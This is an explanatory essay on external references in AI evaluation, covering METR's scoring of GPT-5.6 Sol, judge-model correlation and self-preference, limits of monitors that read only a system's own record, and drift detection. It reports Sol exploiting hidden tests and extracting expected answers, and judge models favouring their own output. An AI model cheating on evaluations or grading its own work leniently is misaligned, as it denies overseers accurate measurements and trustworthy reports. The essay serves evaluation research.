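# External anchors for evaluation, and the conflict of interest when those being judged supply them

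## What is an external anchor, and how can the choice of criterion change a verdict?

AI evaluation tests an AI model, or the company that built it, to find out what the model can do and what harm it might cause. Every evaluation compares the model's behaviour with a reference, such as an answer key or the performance of skilled people. An external anchor is a reference that the system being judged can neither produce nor change. Developers, the companies that build the models, usually have the most money and information for supplying such references, but they also have an interest in the result.

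The details of scoring can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time (METR, 2026). The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol had cheated. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust.

The measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, because the two hours describe how hard the task is for a person.

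### The same runs, three scores

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its measurements, METR gives a model over a hundred software tasks and runs each one six times. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, explains in *METR Time Horizons* that METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of t, the time a human takes to do the task. The curve is p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t)), where the runs determine a and b. The probability of success is one half when a = b·ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b).

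The observations here are Sol's runs. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR counts a gain in score as cheating if it comes from a bug in the test environment or a strategy the task forbids. Nobody disputes what Sol did, but how to count these runs depends on the criterion, the rule that turns observations into a score or a verdict.

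METR's standard criterion counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, about 24 times as much. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but METR then has no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, an upper bound of more than five years of full-time work.

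Each of the three rules for scoring a cheating attempt makes an assumption that the runs cannot confirm. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, though perhaps it could have. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to working it out. Discarding it can also bias the result, because a model may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and the remaining attempts would then overstate its ability. All three rules also depend on detection. METR searches for suspect runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review them. Any cheating they miss counts as a success under all three rules.

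The choice also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Both are from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. At 270 hours, Sol would appear to be a large advance over both.

The 50% success rate is also part of the criterion. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus calls it arbitrary and notes that METR's existing tasks leave plenty of headroom if one demands 80% or 95%. METR has conceded part of this. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) wrote that some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. An 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/b), where b is the steepness. A higher required success rate therefore lowers every model's horizon, but it does not change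 the growth rate as long as b stays about the same from model to model. METR does find that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Marcus's objection is therefore a good one against reading the horizon as a measure of dependable work, but much weaker against the claim that capabilities are growing quickly. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result.

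### Baseline, threshold and verdict

A baseline is the level of performance or risk that a result is compared with. For the time horizon, the baseline is how long people take to complete the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and timed people with relevant expertise. METR still times people on most tasks, using contractors with about five years of experience on average. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and uses estimates for some tasks where it has no reliable times. METR thinks the contractors' times are probably too long, because a contractor who is new to the code is slower than a professional who knows it.

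The choice of baseline affects the result, though in this case less than the treatment of cheating does. An arithmetic mean would make the average human times about 25% longer, according to METR's January note. If every task lengthened by that much, Sol's 11.3 hours would become about 14. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its staff's own peers, and averaging the times differently would not address that objection.

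One can also replace the baseline. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with the success rate that METR's human participants achieved, instead of a fixed 50%, because people fail at long tasks too. That changes the trend, so that models would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has played down its data on human success rates because the participants had little incentive to finish the long tasks. The essay acknowledges that the data are imperfect but still recommends using them. If METR is right about the incentives, the human success rates are too low, and the comparison makes models look closer to human level than they are.

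A threshold is a level, stated in advance, at which a result triggers a consequence. For Sol, the relevant threshold was the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities. METR concluded that Sol did not meet it. If the threshold had instead been a number, such as a horizon of 40 hours (one working week), the same runs would have put Sol below it under METR's standard criterion and above it under either of the others.

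METR avoided this by basing its verdict instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and a set of benchmark scores. The verdict may well be correct. But the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so when METR's own measurement failed, the verdict came to depend partly on evidence from the company whose model METR was judging.

### What can serve as an anchor

The hidden tests in METR's tasks are items with known answers, because the code either passes or fails. The contractors' times are an anchor based on human performance. Both are available before a model's release. Recorded outcomes come later, but they can reveal what no one thought to test. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. Reports to the American database of adverse events after vaccination helped uncover myocarditis, an inflammation of the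 heart muscle, in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines. This led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

A threshold fixed in advance is a different kind of anchor because it contains no information about the model. It is useful because whoever sets it doesn't yet know the result and so can't choose a level to suit it. OpenAI applied such thresholds to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, drawing on the company's own documents, that OpenAI determined Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to do so.

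Because some work has no answer key, METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), relies partly on expert judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The researchers' opinion is external to the models, so it qualifies as an anchor, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a stopwatch reading or a test suite's results.

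### Outside the model, outside the developer

"External" can mean outside the model or outside the developer, and the two are easy to confuse. A reference that the model cannot get at may still be under the developer's control, as when a company owns the questions on a benchmark or OpenAI measures its agents on its own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The human time is a reference outside the agents, but OpenAI chose the tasks, estimated the times and decided what to publish.

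An anchor can also fail when the party being judged did not supply it. METR's tasks belong to METR, and OpenAI had no part in the answers, but Sol still gained access to one. Sol did not change the answer, but comparing a copied answer with the original doesn't show whether a model can solve the problem. When an anchor relies on known answers, the model must therefore be unable to see or change them.

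The book *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) discusses policy engines, which permit or block an AI agent's actions. If the engine's own report is the measure of compliance, a perfectly correct engine will report that every act it examined was compliant, even when other acts bypassed it. A developer that vouched for its agent on this basis would have no external anchor in either sense.

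The nearest example of a reference outside both is a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built. The institute spent five months on a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on none.

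| | The developer controls the reference | The developer does not control the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **The model can get at the reference** | A developer relies on the report of its agent's own policy engine (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*) | Sol extracts the expected answer from one of METR's tasks (METR) |
| **The model cannot get at the reference** | OpenAI measures its agents against its own estimates of human working time (OpenAI) | The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a network that it built (Engadget) |

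The rows concern information, meaning whether the comparison can reveal anything that the model did not put there itself. The columns concern control, meaning who could rewrite the questions, loosen the limit or withhold the result. Fixing a problem with one does not fix a problem with the other. If METR had secured its answers better, Sol could not have read them, and this would be equally true if OpenAI owned the tasks. Handing OpenAI's research tasks to an outside body would remove a conflict of interest but would not make the tasks a better test.

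Control also comes in degrees, since a judged party can have a say in who pays, who picks the evaluator, who grants access, who writes the criterion and who controls publication. The British institute owned its network, but it presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to get the models it tested, which lacked the guardrails of the public versions. METR, a group of about 30 people founded in 2023, is funded mainly by philanthropy but receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* The head of one nonprofit in the field told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

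### Agreement, transparency and Goodhart's law

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is not an external anchor. Ten thermometers from one faulty batch, for example, may agree to a tenth of a degree and all be wrong. Weidinger and colleagues recount that thermometer makers first had to find a liquid that gave consistent readings. The Celsius scale then tied those readings to phase changes in matter, which happen regardless of what the instruments show. Agreement is similarly limited among people or programs that check an AI system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that if a system's record leaves a question open, adding monitors that read the same record does not settle it. Even if METR's reviewers agreed on every instance of cheating in Sol's runs, they would still have to choose between 11 hours and 270.

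Transparency doesn't settle that choice either. METR described all three ways of scoring Sol and the result of each, so readers can see how the results differ, but this doesn't show which rule to adopt. Openness can even damage an anchor, because if the answers were public, models could learn them in training, and the tasks would no longer distinguish a model that can do the work from one that has memorized the answer. So although METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, it keeps some tasks private and runs open-source models only through providers that retain no data.

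Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. The time horizon has become a target, and The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's scores. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and is easiest to apply to tasks that a program can check automatically, as METR's are. A model that has learned to pass automatic checks may do so by any means available, including using the hidden answer. This explanation of Sol's behaviour is plausible but not established, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

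All of this could happen without anyone at OpenAI influencing METR's tasks, so Goodhart's law is a separate problem from the conflict of interest and needs a different remedy. If a developer controls the anchor, someone else can take it over. But a change of control doesn't help if optimisation has made the test a poor measure, and the evaluator then has to write new tasks or score the old ones in another way. METR has tried the second approach in follow-up work, and agents' performance dropped substantially when it graded their output as a whole instead of by automatic check.

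## Why can a system not be certified by its own record?

Li and colleagues prove that an evaluator with no outside reference cannot answer some questions about a system from the system's own record, meaning every input, intermediate state, output and log that the system can read. This holds even when the record is detailed and a monitoring program can read all of it.

### Two runs, one record

Their Proposition 1 has two premises. The first is that two possible runs of the system leave exactly the same record, although the system kept to its goal in one run and departed from it in the other. The second is that the monitor bases its verdict on the record alone. Because the records are identical, the monitor must return the same verdict for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them. It therefore cannot certify the system, if certifying means reporting "no departure" for exactly those runs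 in which there was none. The proof holds for any monitor, however large or well trained.

Their example is a fabricated citation. A bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Reading the citing paper more closely doesn't help, because only a search of the published literature can settle the question. A reader who spots the fake because she knows the journal is also using knowledge from outside the paper. According to an audit that Li and colleagues cite, roughly one biomedical paper in 277 contained a reference to a non-existent work in early 2026.

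They also describe a coding agent that has to update service A but can reach it only through an alias, a name that the deployment system translates into an actual service. If the alias points to service B, the agent updates the wrong service but receives the same responses as if it had updated the right one. An authenticated identifier for the service would remove the ambiguity, so the missing information can be small and easy to supply.

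The argument depends mostly on the premise about identical records, which evaluators have to establish for each use of a system. The premise fails when the record contains everything the verdict depends on. For example, a program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line and needs nothing else, provided someone has correctly stated the theorem to be proved. That statement is then the reference, supplied at the design stage.

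### What the proof leaves open

Certification in this sense allows no mistakes, and few real tests meet that standard. Proposition 1 doesn't rule out a monitor that flags suspicious papers far better than chance, using writing habits that tend to accompany invented references. But accuracy alone can mislead, because a monitor that passed every biomedical paper unread would be right about 276 papers in 277, or 99.6%, and would catch none of the papers with invented references. To measure how many such papers a monitor catches, someone has to look up the references in a sample of papers. Statistical monitoring therefore also needs an outside check, though not for every paper.

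The proof also does not show that the reference must be human. Li and colleagues state that outside information is enough if and only if any two possible runs with the same record and the same outside information also have the same verdict. A database or a sensor can meet that condition. Their title nevertheless calls the anchor ineliminable, and their subtitle names human judgement as a structural requirement. The claim that human judgement is required rests on a separate premise, that the AI systems in question serve human purposes, so people or institutions must authorise the goal and any change to it. This is a claim about authority, and it is nearly true by definition for systems that are stipulated to serve human purposes. One can accept the proof and still reject the claim for other systems.

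The same paper contains an undecidability theorem, which states that no algorithm, given a system's description, can correctly determine in every case whether the system will keep its goal forever. The proof relies on the fact that, for any computer program P, one can construct a system that runs P in the background, one instruction at a time, and switches to a different goal if P ever finishes. Predicting whether this system keeps its goal means predicting whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

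We can infer little about any particular model from this theorem. It rules out any single method that works for all systems, but a given system may still be easy to verify, and simulation can check the systems in the proof over any fixed number of steps. The theorem also doesn't apply to a verifier that may answer "don't know." Nor does it strengthen the case for external anchors, because a verifier outside the system has the same limit as one inside it, provided that both are computer programs. That case therefore has to rest on Proposition 1.

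### The gas gauge and the newspaper

A similar argument appears in philosophy. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her gas gauge without ever having checked it. When the gauge reads full, she believes that the tank is full. She then compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge is right this time. After doing this many times, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

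The gauge in Vogel's example works, so Roxanne's conclusion is true, but she would have reached it just as confidently if the gauge had been stuck on full. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A gauge always matches its own reading, whether it works or not, so even a thousand matches are no evidence that it works. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank would count as knowledge on this view, yet it seems absurd that she could use them to learn that her gauge is reliable.

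Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He considers someone who tries to confirm his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. The mental image cannot confirm the memory if nothing can test whether the image itself is correct. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The copies all agree, but the buyer is no better off than Roxanne, because every copy repeats whatever mistakes the editors made.

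### What agreement is worth

Most real checks are only partly independent of what they check. Suppose two judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They agree in 82% of cases, so an answer they agree on is right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%. If they share every error, they always agree, and their answer is right 90% of the time, the same as with one judge.

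For the cases in between, let r be the correlation between the judges' errors. The probability that both are wrong becomes 0.01 + 0.09r, and an answer they agree on is right with probability (0.81 + 0.09r) / (0.82 + 0.18r). The value of a second judge therefore depends on r, and measuring r requires comparing the judges' answers with correct ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of judge models, which are language models that score or classify the output of other models. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation was 0.39. With that value in the formula above, agreement between two judges that are each 90% accurate raises confidence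 to only about 95%.

Adding more judges helps little when their votes are correlated. A formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), converts k votes with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent votes. For the nine models on Kohli's panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten open-weight models, whose votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

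Some of what Kohli counts as error may be a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence. Yet on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still amounted to only 2.7 independent votes. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help in this test. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all. A panel with one model per family did slightly worse than the full nine. An evaluator who uses a competitor's model as a second judge may therefore gain less independence than expected.

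### Do judge models favour their own output?

The overlap in errors is likely to be greatest when a model judges its own work. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls such an evaluation circular, because a high score may mean only that an answer sounds like something a language model would write. A model's bias toward its own answers is hard to measure, since the model may prefer them because they are better. Researchers therefore need a separate estimate of quality, and their results depend partly on its source.

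Human scores are one external anchor. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models respond to 596 prompts and collected three human ratings of each of the 5,364 responses. They estimated how many extra points each model gave its own responses compared with others that people had rated equally highly, after adjusting for how strict the model was in general. Self-preference was common in these data but not universal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses and those of related models, while two older Claude models showed almost no bias and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses.

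Disputes about quality largely disappear when a program can check the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Among the code that failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own code and code by unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as unrelated models' failures, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so the factor of 20 probably multiplies a small error rate. The mistakes in its code may also be unusually hard to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was to judge, the factor was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

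On a simpler test of whether a response had followed instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 models favoured their own output, though the effect was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote among five models reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias can also be large enough to change a ranking. On a set of 5,000 medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did, after adjustment for its general strictness.

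Newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, out of a possible seven. The shift was 2.9 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 for the smaller of two Qwen models. Claude Opus 5's shift of 0.97 was close to the largest possible for it, because the other models already ranked its answers second on average.

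Hiding the authors' names made almost no difference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average shift fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. The models are more likely responding to a familiar style, or to the ideas about what makes a good answer that shaped their own answers. A review by doctors is still incomplete, so the only reference here is the opinion of the other models. Perhaps Sol is right about its answers and the others underrate them. But this would explain the whole result only if all eight models were better judges of their own answers than the other seven are, which seems unlikely.

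Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, present the most serious challenge to this research. A judge that couldn't answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. They therefore took cases in which the judge's own answer was inferior, replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measured how much the judge's preference changed. On a set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% probability of being the better choice, and the average for other models' wrong answers differed by only 0.3 points. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average for its own wrong answers was 62.0% and the difference was 19.3 points.

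Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeds this baseline. The paper's abstract and introduction describe the remaining 89.6% differently, so the exact share should be treated with some caution, but self-preference does fall steeply in the results for individual models. Most of the judges were older and smaller than those in the medical study, and more of the bias tended to remain in the larger ones. The criticism also applies to the coding results, where grouping by difficulty only partly controls for it, but much less to the medical rankings, which compare different judges' opinions of the same answer.

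If Roytburg and colleagues are right, a model often passes its own mistakes because it cannot tell that they are mistakes. This is the shared-error case from the calculation above, and it makes the model a poor check on itself even if it has no preference for its own work. The explanation therefore matters less for certification than for choosing a remedy. An unrelated judge could remove the effect of a model's preference for its own style, but if the judge fails on the same questions as the model, the evaluator needs an answer key or an expert. A developer that uses its own models to grade how far they have automated its research has to deal with both problems.

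### Who checks the anchor?

If a judge needs a reference, the reference seems to need one too. Either the checking never ends, or it stops at something nobody has checked. In the second case, the anchor appears no better founded than Roxanne's gauge. Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), offers a solution. The first thermometer makers had no correct thermometer to compare theirs with, but they still arrived at reliable ones.

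Investigators of temperature started from bodily sensation, which is a poor guide, since lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. But sensation was good enough to show that a column of air or liquid generally expands when heated. Once people trusted instruments based on this expansion, they could use them to correct sensation, because an instrument gave the same reading for the lukewarm water whichever hand was in it. The boiling point of water then served as a fixed mark for numerical scales. But thermometers built on that mark helped show that the boiling point varied, since water can boil at a slightly higher temperature in glass than in metal. Investigators turned to the steam above the water, which gave a steadier mark.

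In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. Two different readings of one temperature cannot both be correct, so Regnault could reject mercury as a standard without having a perfect one to compare it with. The air thermometers' agreement did not prove them right, because thermometers that share a fault can also agree.

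Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. This differs from Roxanne's procedure because the standards go wrong for different reasons. A hand adapts to the water it has just been in, whereas a thermometer misreads because of its glass or its liquid, so their readings can differ in ways that are informative to the investigator. An anchor can therefore be fallible, as long as its errors differ from those of the thing it checks and someone can correct it. The process also took generations, and it relies on a standard staying unchanged long enough for people to find its faults, which is less certain for judge models whose scoring changes over time.

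An imperfect anchor can still make a long task reliable, as a model of repeated checks from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose that each step has at least a 95% chance of being correct if the earlier steps were, and that an outside check follows every 13 steps. The chance that a stretch of 13 steps is entirely correct is then at least 0.95^13, or about 51%. If the check repairs 99% of the stretches that went wrong and never spoils a correct one, a 100-step task has at least a 96% chance of being correct after every one of its eight checks. If the check repairs only half of the faulty stretches, that lower bound falls to 11%.

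The repair rate in this calculation applies to the errors the system makes. A check might catch 99% of errors in general and still miss most of these if it shares the system's blind spots. People can acquire a model's blind spots too. Dietz points to research in which reviewers who saw a machine's verdict before forming their own tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. Her prototype therefore has experts write what a good answer must contain before they see any suggestion from the model. The model then only searches the answers for those points. Dietz argues for this division of labour but does not measure whether it makes the scores more accurate.

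## How do anchors drift, and how can the drift be detected?

From 1889 to 2019, one kilogram was by definition the mass of the International Prototype Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept six official copies beside it but rarely compared them, because handling and cleaning can change a metal surface. A comparison that ended in 1992 showed that the copies had gained an average of about 50 micrograms (50 parts in a billion) relative to the prototype over roughly a century.

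The weighings could show only that the difference in mass between the prototype and its copies had changed. The prototype may have lost material, the copies may have gained some, or both. A change that affected all seven cylinders equally would have gone undetected. Under the definition, however, the copies had become heavier. If someone had filed a gram off the prototype, every other object would officially have gained about 0.1% in mass.

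In May 2019, metrologists replaced the cylinder with the Planck constant, which relates energy to frequency in quantum physics. Its unit combines the kilogram, the metre and the second. Physical constants already defined the metre and the second, so fixing the Planck constant at 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ also fixed the kilogram. A laboratory can now determine a mass with a Kibble balance, which sets an object's weight against an electromagnetic force. If the balance is faulty, another laboratory can find the error with its own balance, or by a different method that counts the atoms in a silicon sphere. The old prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, so it could not be wrong, but laboratories can now measure it like any other object's. Their results still disagree slightly, so the new definition didn't remove measurement error.

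Many evaluations of AI rely on the judgement of models or people, and both can change. A valid mathematical proof stays valid, but no comparable fixed standard defines a helpful answer.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

Companies that run AI products often have a judge model score the answers continuously, and staff investigate when the average falls. Another company may host the judge and update it without notice. A lower average can then mean that the answers got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted*, a preprint by Yitao Li (2026), proposes a way to tell the two apart.

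Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside a collection of items that people have already scored, called the anchor set. Neither the items nor the human scores change afterwards. The judge scores the whole set once, which records how far its scores normally are from the human ones. Then, at every fifth position in the stream of new answers, the current judge rescores one anchor drawn at random. The gap between judge and people is

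g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

where y is the judge's score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that they agree. The anchors don't come from the product's current output, so a decline in the product cannot change g.

Suppose people scored an answer 0.75 and the judge originally scored it 0.80. The gap is then (0.80 − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.525. After an update, the judge scores the same answer 0.60, and the gap falls to 0.425.

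One such change could be due to chance, so Li accumulates evidence by betting that the judge has become stricter. The bet starts with 1 unit, and each rescoring multiplies the current amount by 1 + λ(g₀ − g), where g₀ is the average gap at the start and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If g₀ is 0.525 and λ is 1, the rescoring in the example multiplies the amount by 1.10. A second bet tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

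If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1. The amount then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. On Li's main dataset the judge scores five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and each has two bets. With an alarm at 100, the ten bets together have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. If every rescoring showed the example's fall of 0.20, the alarm would come after 49 rescorings, or about 245 positions in the stream. A fall of 0.05 would take 187 rescorings at the same bet size, so subtle changes in a judge can go unnoticed for a long time.

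The guarantee matters because the usual practice, according to Li, is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level repeatedly on a moving window as data arrive. Each test has a small chance of a false alarm, and the chances add up. In Li's simulations, this procedure raised an alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. On a second dataset, of text summaries, it did so in 67%. The betting method raised false alarms in 3% of streams on both datasets.

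A separate process monitors the product's own scores for a decline. If the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within a set number of positions after it, the method reports that the judge changed. If only the product alarm has gone off by the end of that window, the method reports that the product changed.

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with the change at item 300. In the first test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave slightly higher scores on most qualities. The method detected this change in 60 of 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but Li points out that this follows partly from the design, because the product process reacts only to falling scores, which a more lenient judge rarely produces.

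A stricter scoring prompt is a harder test, because it lowers the product's scores and can set off the wrong alarm. With a waiting period of 300 positions, the method blamed the judge in 110 of 120 runs and the product in the other 10. With a waiting period of 50, it blamed the product in 29. The stricter prompt had a larger effect on the summaries, and there the method was right in all 120 runs. (Li's abstract puts this at 240 of 240, but the results table contains 120.)

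In half of those 120 runs the product had also become worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict because a changed judge makes the product alarm untrustworthy. The verdict does not clear the product, which has to be evaluated again. If the company under evaluation also controls the judge, it could get the product alarm set aside by changing the judge when the product declines.

The method also needs enough anchors. When Li used 50 instead of 200, and rescored one at every twentieth position, the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. In these runs, the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25, a larger shift than most real changes. A company that uses the method with too few anchors may be worse off than one that doesn't use it, because it would have false confidence in the wrong diagnosis.

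### Rising standards among people

Li's method takes the human scores as fixed, but people might score the same items differently a year later. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that this probably happened on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this public website write a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models, and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad".

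Some of the models were fixed versions, such as dated releases and models with published weights. Chen and colleagues used pairs of these unchanging models as the reference, with 1,260,967 votes cast by visitors between May 2023 and August 2024. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024. Across those pairs it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, although the later votes came on average only about five months after the earlier ones.

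People's preferences between the two models were much steadier. When voters chose an answer in 2024, they picked the stronger model's about as often in August as in January. The reverse happened with the kilogram, where comparisons between cylinders revealed a relative change but would have missed a shared one. On Arena, the relative verdicts stayed about the same while the standard applied to both models moved, and a leaderboard built on wins and losses would not show that movement.

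A change in who votes can't explain the whole rise. Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. The log identifies voters by network address, so some of these voters may be several people. Later arrivals were also harsher than earlier ones, starting with their first recorded vote.

Harder prompts are a more serious alternative explanation. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, subject, difficulty and length, the rise shrank only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. But the public log contains no prompt text, and the measured features explain just 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues estimate that unmeasured features could account for the entire trend if all prompt features together explained about 23% of that variation, which seems high but not impossible.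 The data also end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising at this rate.

Because of the drift, anyone who measured quality by the share of comparisons in which voters rejected both answers would have concluded that the models had not improved. That share was 19.4% at the beginning of the period and 20.6% at the end, yet a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

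Evaluators can use unchanged models to correct for this drift. Chen and colleagues took 18 frequently judged models and, for each one, estimated the monthly change in strictness from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting that change reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the drift was largely common to all models. After the correction, four of the 18 still showed a significant upward or downward trend.

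### Drift and justified revision

A person may have good reason to judge the same answer more strictly than she did before. If she wanted an outline in 2023 but wants a working program in 2024, the old answer is less useful to her. She may also have learned to recognise invented references, which would make her later verdict more accurate. Or she may have become used to better answers.

Whether to correct for such changes depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the rejection rate for a product rises from 15% to 23%, and the rate for unchanged reference models also rises by 8 points. The product has not got worse by the old standard, so its developer has no reason to look for a fault in the latest update. But it now satisfies fewer users, and subtracting the 8 points would hide this from someone deciding whether to keep paying for it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing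 two figures, one based on a fixed standard and one based on the current standard.

They also suggest a stricter reference than unchanged models, which still receive new prompts every day. An evaluator could save the prompts and answers and have people judge them again later. If people reject the saved answers more often, their standard has risen. If those verdicts stay the same while rejections of new answers rise, the tasks have probably become harder. To learn whether a new standard is better than the old one, someone would still have to check whether the newly rejected answers contain errors that earlier voters missed.

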